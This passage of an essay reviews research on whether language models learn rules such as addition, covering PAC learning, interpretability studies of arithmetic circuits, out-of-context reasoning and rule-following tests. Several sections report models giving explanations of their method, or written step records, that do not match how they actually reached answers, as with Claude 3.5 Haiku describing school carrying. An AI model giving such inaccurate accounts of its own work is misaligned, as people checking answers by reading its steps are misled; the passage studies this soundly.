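where N is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. Valiant's version covers functions with two possible outputs, such as yes and no, but the proof works for more.

Suppose the candidates are all the functions that can be specified in 100 bits. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and m is about 7,400.

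A candidate that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 99% chance of fitting one random example. Its chance of fitting all 7,400 examples is below 0.99 to the power 7,400, or about 5 × 10⁻³³. Even if all 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them would fit every example would be below 1%.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so allowing 200-bit descriptions takes about 14,300 examples, roughly twice as many. Aaronson regards this as a partial justification for preferring simple hypotheses. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so it is less likely that a wrong one among them will fit the examples by chance.

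The theorem depends on several assumptions. Aaronson considers the most serious to be that the examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution. If every number in the examples is below 57, plus and quus both fit, and both will give correct outputs for the new inputs, which will also be below 57. If the numbers instead range evenly from 0 to 99, about 68% of pairs include a number that is 57 or more, and five random examples have a 99.6% chance of ruling out quus. But no number of these examples would rule out a version of quus that departs from addition only above a billion.

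The theorem also allows rare errors. A function that makes one mistake across the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 is right 99.99% of the time and counts as good in the calculation above. Aaronson notes that no finite number of examples is enough if ε has to be zero.

The theorem also gives no method for finding a candidate that fits the examples. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are functions that no fast method can learn, even though the examples contain enough information to identify them.

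The theorem is also hard to apply to a language model. If the candidates are all the functions that Llama 3 8B could compute with different weights, and each weight takes 16 bits, a description has 128 billion bits. The formula then requires nearly nine trillion examples for 99% accuracy, far more than the half a million sums up to 1,000. A later version of the theorem, by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, replaces the number of candidates with the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line this number is two, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. This version covers some infinite classes of candidates, but it still assumes that new inputs resemble the examples.

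Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this assumption fails when people most need it. They describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. She can't tell from the model's 95% score on a benchmark whether to believe this diagnosis. She might check how the model did on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know. They conclude that she needs evidence about the process inside the model, because that stays the same from one case to the next.

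### Adding on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added modulo 113. In this kind of arithmetic the numbers go from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network represented each number as an angle. If the angles for the two inputs are u and v, standard identities give the cosine and sine of their sum:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

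sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The network then compared u + v with the angle w of each possible answer, in effect computing cos(u + v − w). This equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for the others. The network did this for several ways of spacing the numbers around the circle and added up the results, which made the right answer stand out.

Early in training, the network had only memorised its examples. The circular method developed later and replaced the memorised table, so in this case the researchers found a single algorithm. Quus-like exceptions are easy to rule out here, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and anyone can run the network on all of them.

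### Partial rules in Llama and Claude

General-purpose language models turned out to be messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, chiefly Llama 3 8B, on questions such as 226 − 68. They ran the model on one question, replaced the activity of one part with its activity from another question, and counted the part as important if the answer changed a lot. The important parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within these parts, about 200 neurons (the network's basic processing units) in each of the later layers were enough.

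Most of these neurons follow a simple partial rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond, for example, when a number is even or falls within a certain range. None of them gives the answer alone. Suppose the correct answer is 158. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results that end in 8, the remaining candidates are 158, 168 and 178, so further rules have to favour 158.

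Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on questions to which the rule applied, and by less on other questions. The model still answered most of the affected questions correctly because several other rules supported the same answer.

They call the result a "bag of heuristics", neither a table of sums nor a general algorithm. The questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. They had expected the model to fail when too few rules covered a question. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public training snapshots, the partial rules built up gradually. They already produced most of the correct answers in the earliest snapshot examined, and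 there was no sign of a separate method that they had replaced.

*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that Google's Gemma-2-2b performs well at addition without having learned one general algorithm.

These findings make Kripke's argument a practical concern. A set of partial rules can agree with addition on every sum in a test and still fail on other sums, where their combined support favours a wrong answer. Looking inside showed how this happens but did not give a simple way to predict which sums would fail.

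In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its activity down into features, patterns they could describe in words, such as "a number ending in 6". The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum as about 92, from "something near 36" and "something near 60". The other used only the last digits, through a feature that works like one entry in a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

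When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the trace matched this. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe how people add. A correct statement of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the model used the rule to get the answer.

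The memorised entry for 6 and 9 was active in many other contexts. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that an observation that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal had appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

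Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore combined a small table with partial rules. The table has one entry for each pair of last digits instead of one for each sum, so it also applies to sums that were not in the model's training data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the same types of features in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Both results concern small numbers, so expecting the two routes to work for ten-digit numbers still means extrapolating from a finite record, in this case of internal activity instead of outputs.

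### One adder for months and numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a single algorithm. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. It did this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and so could have moved six places around a circle of twelve, much as Nanda's network did with 113.

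They tested this by copying activity from one question into another. When they copied the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They also copied activity from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, whereas the result should have been 2, for the second month, if it had moved around a circle of months. Across the questions about months, this test produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

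Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group tracks the remainder when the sum is divided by a different number (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). For 18 + 4, the group for 2 indicates that the sum is even, and the groups for 5, 10 and 20 each indicate a remainder of 2. The answer, 22, fits all of these. The same neurons do this for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

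The model is less good at turning the sum into a month. It was right on 82% of questions about months when the interval was at most a year, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. In 63% of Feucht and colleagues' tests on questions it got wrong, the model had the correct sum inside it but failed to convert it. For twenty months after October, for example, that sum is 30. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model couldn't do the addition.

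The answers that were 100 too high are a real example of something similar to quus. Each circle size divides 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same place on all six circles. These features alone don't distinguish a mechanism for addition from one that starts again at 100. Both mechanisms give the same answers to questions about months, because the sums stay small. Feucht and colleagues suspect that other neurons, which their selection left out, track larger amounts.

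Their account seems to conflict with the "bag of heuristics", especially since both teams studied small Llama 3 models. The two accounts differ partly in how they describe the same thing. Under the "bag of heuristics", a neuron that responds to even results is a separate partial rule, while under the other account it is part of the circle of size 2. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their types of rule because people can recognise them. They also studied all four operations and sixteen layers, and they consider circular features only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, favour a single algorithm. They report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by combining the helices for the two inputs. Church warned that there are many standards for when two rules count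 as the same, and these teams apply different ones.

### Steps that never appeared in the training text

Arithmetic and explanations of it are common in training text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) controlled everything the model saw. They generated 500,000 random programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid, each with six to ten instructions such as "move", "turn left" or "put down a marker". For each program, the training text gave five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and then the program, but never the grids in between. They trained the model only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

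Jin and Rinard tested whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote. They trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from a larger network's activity, on the robot's position, its direction, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The best type of probe reached 82% accuracy, and accuracy rose as the model got better at writing correct programs.

A probe's accuracy isn't conclusive, because the model might store only the instructions written so far and the probe might learn to follow them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions without changing the text or the model's activity. One version swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". Another gave every instruction a new meaning, such as "move" for "turn right". They trained new probes to find where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the model had stored only the instructions,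 the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. With a mid-sized probe, accuracy was 79% for the real meanings, 77% for the swapped turns and 67% when every meaning changed.

This is evidence against the model relying on a table of starting and final grids, since such a table has no intermediate steps to represent. It suggests that the model had learned what each instruction does, and so had partial rules it could combine into new programs. But the drop for swapped turns is small, and the largest probe lost only about six points under the more thorough change. The programs also had no loops or branches. And a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it to choose the next instruction. Kripke's sceptic could add that the probes tested only finitely many programs, so they would have missed a robot that turned the wrong way after its fiftieth instruction.

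### Does looking inside answer Kripke?

Kripke considered a similar proposal, that a machine could embody the function a person means. He objected that a real machine is finite and can break down. We can say that it computes addition and sometimes malfunctions only by appealing to what its designer intended. This is even harder with a language model, because nobody designed the part that adds. The answer 114 is a mistake because people want the model to add, not because of anything in the 28 neurons.

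So internal evidence helps with the accountant's question about which numbers the model will print, though it doesn't supply the fact Kripke's sceptic asked for, which would make 125 the correct answer for this model. Quus has an exception at 57, so a network that computes quus must contain something that responds to 57. Researchers can look for that inside the network, but they can't detect it from outputs for smaller numbers, however many they collect.

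Finding a sound mechanism in a model supports a good prediction only if that mechanism controls the output. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models usually have many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, and that the good ones can be outweighed. They would say that a model understands something only if it has sound mechanisms, uses them in the right cases, and produces answers determined by them. In the questions about months, for example, the model could have the right sum and still name the wrong month.

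Researchers can sometimes check all of this in small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add whole numbers with several digits and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases that ordinary training might neglect. Within the range they verified, we know which function the network computes without having to guess from examples. Feucht and colleagues' account of Llama 3.1 8B is less complete, because their 28 neurons reproduce only most of one layer's contribution to addition, and they did not study how the model turns a sum into a month.

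## Does a model trained only on outputs learn the rule?

Llama and Claude were trained on both sums and explanations of how to add, so it is hard to tell which taught them addition. A cleaner test is to give a function a meaningless name, train a model on its outputs alone, and ask the model what the function is. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues did this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They were testing out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that are spread across the training data and absent from the prompt.

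### Nineteen functions with made-up names

The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5, meaning they continued its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Each training example was a few lines of Python that applied a function with a random six-letter name to a whole number from −99 to 98, and the model had to give the result. None of the examples defined the function. In one example, a function called "kwoats" takes −75 and returns −19. Both "divide by 4 and round down" and "add 56" give this result, so the model could identify the function only by combining examples.

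Some of the 19 functions added or subtracted a constant, as in x + 14 and x − 1. Others multiplied the input by 3, took its remainder after division by 2, or tested whether it was at least 3. Two were affine functions, 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, which multiply the input by one number and add another.

The dataset had 96,000 examples. About half combined functions from a group of eight with each other or with whole numbers, for example by applying one function to the output of another. The other half, roughly 48,000, covered 19 × 198 = 3,762 function-input pairs, so each pair appeared about 13 times.

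A model that had only memorised the 3,762 outputs could therefore answer every question of the kind it was trained on. Treutlein and colleagues needed different kinds of questions to get evidence of a rule. They asked the model to define a function in one line of Python, and checked the answer by running it on a range of inputs. They gave it an output and asked for an input that would produce it. They also asked it to combine functions that had appeared only separately in training. The prompts contained no example outputs, and the model had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with new names and new training examples.

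### What the model could say about them

GPT-3.5 might answer "x + 14" whenever it is asked to define an unfamiliar function, which would make it right about one of the 19. To allow for this, the researchers compared how often the model gave this answer for the right name with how often it gave it for the other names. If a model had learned which 19 functions were in use but not which name belonged to which, and picked among them at random, it would say "x + 14" about one time in 19 for any name. To do better, it would have to connect names to functions.

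The finetuned models beat the baseline on all the questions about what a function was. They wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions but did poorly on the more complex affine ones.

The models could also find an input that gives a stated output, even though the training examples always gave the input first. Earlier research had found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that their models applied what they already knew about inverting functions. But some of these questions were easy because the researchers accepted any input that gives the stated output. For the remainder on division by 2, half of all whole numbers are correct.

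The models were much worse at combining functions. Their accuracy was 6 percentage points above the baseline when they had to apply one function to the output of another, and 20 points above it when they had to add or subtract two outputs. These were also the only types of question the models had practised, using the other eight functions. The researchers included this practice because the task was too hard without it.

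Very similar functions could give very different results. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a constant, but not which one. Models in a separate experiment could define x + 883, so large constants were not the problem. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including chance, but don't settle on one.

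They also gave the original GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt, again without written reasoning. It beat the baseline but did worse overall than the finetuned models. If GPT-3.5 has trouble finding the rule with the examples in front of it, a finetuned model is unlikely to find it by recalling memorised examples during a single forward pass. The model probably did most of the work of finding the rule during finetuning, when learning "add 14" would have compressed a list of 198 outputs into something much shorter. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, similarly suggests that some of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

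### Two functions without names

A name gives the model something to associate with a rule, but real data may not include one. Treutlein and colleagues therefore designed a version without names. They trained each model on two functions from a list of five: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, half of x rounded down, and the remainder on division by 2. Each training example gave three inputs and their outputs for one of the two functions, without indicating which function it was or that there were two.

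The researchers then listed all five functions and asked which ones could have been used. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right two. The models did poorly in absolute terms but better than the baseline, and they also did better than chance at saying how many functions there were. So a model can learn something about the rules behind its outputs without a name to attach them to. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the paper's senior author called this result "not that impressive" and said its purpose was to rule out explanations that depend on names.

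### When definitions and outputs disagree

Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add by the method it described, and GPT-3.5's definitions might also be unconnected to its outputs. A reader raised this possibility in the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots* by asking whether a model that states the wrong rule also gives outputs that follow that rule.

For each model and function, one of the researchers compared how often the model's definitions were correct with how often it gave correct outputs for inputs outside the training range. The correlation was only about 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the function 1.75x, one model was right on 82% of inputs outside the training range, but the definitions it gave included 1.5x, 2x, 2.8x, 3.5x and 15.72x. Its outputs fitted the true rule much better than they fitted its own definitions.

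In this case, the model clearly wasn't getting its outputs from the rule it stated. But this was a single function in a single model, and he thought others might show a closer connection.

### A new rule or a familiar one?

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes argued that the results were unsurprising. GPT-3.5 could already discuss a function such as x − 176 if someone wrote it in a prompt, so something inside the model must represent that function. In his account, each finetuning step slightly strengthens the connection between the new name and this representation. Once the connection is strong enough, the model can define or invert the function using abilities it already had.

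One of the researchers replied that this could not be automatic, because the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at stating rules. In the interview, Evans pointed to the range of functions the models had learned, including some with large constants, and to the experiment with two functions. But he accepted that Byrnes's explanation could account for part of the result.

The answer depends largely on what counts as a function the model already knew. The model may never have seen x + 883, but it knows how to add and knows the number 883. Byrnes didn't think prior exposure mattered, because models can also handle other new combinations of familiar ideas, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. If "known" covers everything the model could already have written down, then finetuning resembles the learner in Valiant's theorem, which picks a function from a list of candidates to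 fit the examples. In that case, the model learns which rule the name "kwoats" refers to, but doesn't learn a rule it couldn't express before.

Evans suggested testing this by first training a model to predict a complicated function that it represents badly, and then checking whether it learns and describes that function more easily under a new name. If so, what a model can learn to state would depend on what it can already represent.

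### A single added vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence inside a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, for an explanation like Byrnes's. They repeated the functions experiment, but finetuned the model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

For 3x + 2, the finetuned model answered almost no questions about the function's definition correctly when Wang and colleagues put extra weights in every layer, but it did well when they put them in only one early layer. They suggest that training only one layer prevents overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to other questions.

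They then measured what the extra weights in that one layer contributed as the model processed different texts. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the extra weights add another vector to it. The added vectors lay along almost the same line whether the text was a training example or a passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French fleet. Finetuning had apparently trained the weights to add one vector, more or less regardless of the text.

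To check this, Wang and colleagues trained a single vector instead of the extra weights and added it wherever the function's name appeared. The vector worked at least as well. Nothing else in Gemma had changed, so it must already have had whatever it uses to multiply by 3, add 2 and describe the result. They hypothesize that the model already represents the function and that the vector steers it towards that representation.

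The vector usually didn't resemble the difference between the model's activity on a phrase such as "divide_by_four" and its activity on the new name, as it should if it made the name a synonym for that phrase. Training from different random starting points also produced considerably different vectors. Many different vectors can therefore make the model behave as if it knows the function, and it is unclear what they have in common. *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness* also reproduced many examples of out-of-context reasoning with one vector, and suggests that finding other mechanisms may require more complex behaviours or models.

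Wang and colleagues' experiment seems to be the closest repeat of the functions test on a newer model. Because of the cost, Treutlein and colleagues did not run that test on GPT-4, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on their four other tasks. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett 2025) examines rules that a model is less likely to have learned before finetuning. It reports that models finetuned to make decisions can accurately state how much weight they learned to give each attribute of the options. Further training made these reports more accurate, including for decisions that the models had not learned through finetuning.

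### When every sum is one too high

A model's weights don't change when it learns from examples in its prompt, so if it follows an unfamiliar rule there, it must be using abilities it already has. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used "off-by-one addition" to study how this works. The prompt contains sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. The model answers 7 if it follows the pattern and 6 if it adds normally.

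All six models tested learned to follow the pattern, and more examples always helped. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, were nearly perfect after eight examples with numbers up to 999. The models could not have copied the answer, because it never appeared among the examples.

Ye and colleagues traced the process in Gemma 2 9B, concentrating on attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. As the model reads "1 + 1 =", it predicts 2. When the next token is 3, one group of heads records the discrepancy. At the final equals sign, another group retrieves this record and raises the answer by one. The researchers call this "function induction" because these heads carry over an operation instead of copying a token.

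With 16 examples of single-digit sums, the model followed the pattern 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the output of six of these heads with the output they produce after ordinary sums, that rate fell to 0%, and the model did ordinary addition with 100% accuracy. Replacing the output of six random heads in the same way made little difference.

The heads add one only in combination, like the partial rules in Llama 3 8B. Given a number x, one head makes x + 1 more likely, another makes all digits above x more likely, and others make x or x − 1 less likely. The same mechanism also operates in other tasks, including addition in base 8.

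Off-by-one addition is probably rare in training text, so the rule as a whole is likely new to the model. But the model still adds in the usual way and then makes a small correction, so it has learned a new combination of familiar operations.

### Predicting without being able to state the rule

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gave four models examples in a prompt and compared how well they predicted new cases with how well they stated the rule. Each example described an item by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled it yes or no. A typical rule might be "yes if the second attribute is low and the fifth is medium or high". Other rules required only one of several conditions to hold, or at least a certain number of them. The researchers told the models how the conditions combined and gave them 100 or 200 examples, enough to rule out every other rule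 of the permitted kind.

The models labelled 67% to 83% of new items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers labelled the same items using each model's stated rule, only 50% to 63% of the labels were correct. The stated rules gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the items that the models had labelled correctly without stating a rule.

Most of the stated rules were far too complicated. The models listed about seven attributes on average, nearly all of those available, and never identified exactly the ones that mattered. Their stated rules almost never matched the true rule. Asking for written reasoning didn't reliably help. The models labelled items much more accurately when the researchers gave them the true rule, so applying an explicit rule was not the main difficulty.

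Telling the models which attributes mattered and which levels counted usually led to a correct rule, which is unsurprising because this information is the whole rule for two of the three types. In another test, the researchers gave the same hints but added one wrong level for each attribute. The examples still contained enough evidence to correct the error, but success fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, in one case from 81% to zero. The models seem to have relied more on the hints than on the examples.

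The four models are all open-weight and date from early 2025 or before. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports results for stronger models on a different task. In that task, models read long random walks through a hidden layout of states, such as a line, and then had to use that layout for something else. Leading models that reason in writing did better than open-weight ones, especially on lines, but didn't fully solve the task.

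Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state rules. Before training, it never fully stated a rule of the type used in training, but it predicted 64% of labels correctly. After training only on stating rules, it stated 96% of them correctly, but its prediction accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on both tasks raised its accuracy to 97% for stating rules and 98% for predicting labels, and the improvement carried over to types of rule left out of training. A model can therefore be good at stating a rule and bad at predicting its outputs, or the other way round, depending on what its training rewarded.

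## Does a model that can state a rule apply it to new cases?

The models that Liu and colleagues tested rarely worked out the rule behind their examples. But a model may not need to work out the rule, because it has already written a formula or been given a procedure in the prompt. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that language models often state a rule correctly and then get its outputs wrong, whereas people who can explain long division can usually do it. Researchers disagree about whether such a model lacks the rule or has it and makes mistakes when applying it.

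### Using a formula on new numbers

Barman and colleagues, in the paper that applies Kripke's argument to benchmarks, also tested whether models can use their own formulas. In one of their word problems, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Her daily income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18, and the general formula is (a − b − c)d. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The same formula gives (347 − 89 − 53) × 17, or $3,485.

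The researchers used 214 such pairs. Each model had to solve the matching problem directly, write a formula for the original problem, and then, in a new prompt, apply its own formula to the numbers in the matching problem. The table shows the results for two open-weight models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Solved the matching problem directly | Applied its own formula | Applied its own formula when the largest number had 13 digits |
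|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

These models score almost equally on direct answers, but they are about 15 points apart when they have to use their own formulas. The researchers never replaced a model's wrong formula with a correct one, so some of the failures come from wrong formulas. To isolate the other failures, they looked at the 191 problems where Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula. It got 181 of these right with the ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits.

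Other models did worse. Llama 3.1 70B wrote correct formulas for more than 85% of the problems, but its success rate in applying them fell from 59.3% with ordinary numbers to 2.3% with the largest ones. OLMo-2 32B wrote correct formulas for about 78% and got no answers right with the largest numbers.

The models seem to have had trouble with large numbers because the arithmetic is hard, not because they couldn't use a formula. When Qwen3-32B solved the 13-digit problems directly, with the same list of labelled quantities, it got 45.3% right, nearly the same as with its formula. The researchers had also switched off its written reasoning mode and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and they counted rounded answers as wrong.

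In another of their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B could do nearly every step of a rule but usually got the final answer wrong unless it wrote the intermediate results. The numbered rules were made of one to five operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring, and the model was right on 99.6% of the individual calculations. With the same rules, it was right 27.5% of the time when it had to give only the final answer and 97.2% of the time when it also had to write the intermediate results. The higher figure is close to the 98% expected from five steps at 99.6% each.

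### Adding by a prescribed method

Barman and colleagues also gave models a complete procedure for addition, the method taught in schools, written as a rule that applies to its own output. The rule tracks the unused digits of the two numbers, the carry, and the digits of the answer so far. Each step adds the last digit of each number and the carry, writes down one digit of the answer, and removes the digits it has used. For 95 + 17, the first step adds 5 and 7 to get 12, so it writes 2, carries 1 and leaves 9 and 1. The next step adds 9, 1 and the carry to get 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. No digits remain, so the rule puts the carry in front and returns 112.

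Each step of long addition requires only adding two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. Yet Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, with 100 problems at each length. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

The models also had to write down the state of the calculation after every step, so the researchers could check whether they had followed the rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a fully correct record. (The paper's appendix says that even more lenient scoring found no correct execution. If that includes the five-digit sums, the true figure is lower than 24.)

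For 55,900 + 40,560, for example, the model removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 as the answer digit at every step. Its final state would have given 100,000, but it answered 96,460, which is correct. Across all lengths, it gave 594 correct sums, and only 28 of them matched the result of the steps it had written.

Qwen3-32B must therefore have found most of these sums in some other way, perhaps with partial rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. It may still know addition, just as a pupil who ignores the instructions, does a sum in her head and then fills in the worksheet carelessly can still add. In Church's terms, her method and the prescribed one can be the same function in extension but different in intension. The figure of 90 measures how well the model adds five-digit numbers, and the figure of 24 measures how often it carried out this rule.

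The lower figure matters to anyone who wants to check an answer by reading the steps, since the steps here usually had little to do with the answer. It also matters for longer numbers, because the prescribed rule works at any length if each step is right, whereas the model's own method usually failed at 35 digits. Even so, at that length Qwen3-32B got 39% of the sums right when the prompt included the rule, compared with 26% when it gave only the answer and 14% when it chose its own steps. The researchers don't explain why a mostly wrong record of the steps should help.

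Models also differ in how often their correct answers come from correct calculations. One test used 500 yes-or-no geometry questions. The prompt stated the rule, such as how to check whether three points lie on a line, and the model had to show its calculation before answering. OLMo-2 32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, but got both the calculation and the answer right on only 17.6%. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 66.2% and 64.8%, so when its answer was right, it had nearly always applied the rule.

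All ten models in these experiments are open-weight, with at most 70 billion weights, and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The results show that the gap exists in such models, but they don't measure how large it is in the best ones.

### Slips and missing rules

Someone who knows a rule can still make mistakes applying it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance of completing 35 steps without an error is 0.99³⁵, or about 70%, so it gives a wrong answer about 30% of the time. With 69 steps, it gives a wrong answer about half the time.

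In the addition results, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.1% per digit. At that rate, it would get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the 35-digit sums right, and 35% of the 50-digit sums. It actually got 39% and 28%, which is reasonably close to what a constant error rate would produce, given that there were only 100 problems at each length. Llama 3.1 70B got 82% of five-digit sums right, so at a constant error rate it would get 25% of the 35-digit sums right, but it got none.

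Even such a steep fall doesn't prove that a rule is missing. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the simple calculation above fits real data poorly, because errors at different steps are related. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up as the network gathers information from a long text, and that it produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and a number q for how many kinds of wrong token compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula becomes

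accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. If we choose r to match Llama's 82% at five digits, the formula gives about 3% at 35 digits, close to the observed zero. But the same version would put Qwen3-32B at about 5% instead of 39%, so it doesn't describe both models.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, including some where the prompt supplied the algorithm, but it failed completely in one case. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic, so slips may not explain all the errors.

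Accuracy at different lengths is therefore not enough to separate slips from a missing rule. The errors themselves are more informative.

| Check | Expected if the model has the rule but slips | Expected if the model lacks part of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a problem with small changes in wording | The errors move to different steps | The same error comes back |
| Give a single step on its own | It is nearly always right | It is wrong whenever it needs the missing part |
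| Sort the errors by type of step | They are spread over all types, with more on the harder ones | They gather in one type, such as steps with a carry |

A model that computed quus instead of addition would be an extreme case of a model using a wrong rule, because it would make errors only when at least one of the numbers being added was 57 or more, and its wrong answer would always be 5.

The errors in Qwen3-32B's written records look more like the result of a missing rule than random slips. The model removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its answer digit was right in only 14.2% and its carry in only 49.4%, about what it would have scored on carries by always writing 0. Random slips would not leave one part of the procedure almost perfect and another no better than a constant guess. Yet the model's final sums were often right, and most long sums need carries,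 so it evidently could take carries into account when it produced an answer, even though it didn't when it wrote out the steps.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute over this distinction concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule for solving it is short. The player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same rule each time to move the smaller stack. With N disks this takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

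Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to models that reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the algorithm. The researchers had expected carrying out a given method to be much easier than finding one, and they concluded that the models were limited in following logical steps.

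A constant error rate would also make accuracy collapse as disks are added. With a 1% chance of error per move, a model would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten (1,023 moves). Supplying the algorithm wouldn't help a model that already knew it, and the model probably did, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard example in programming courses.

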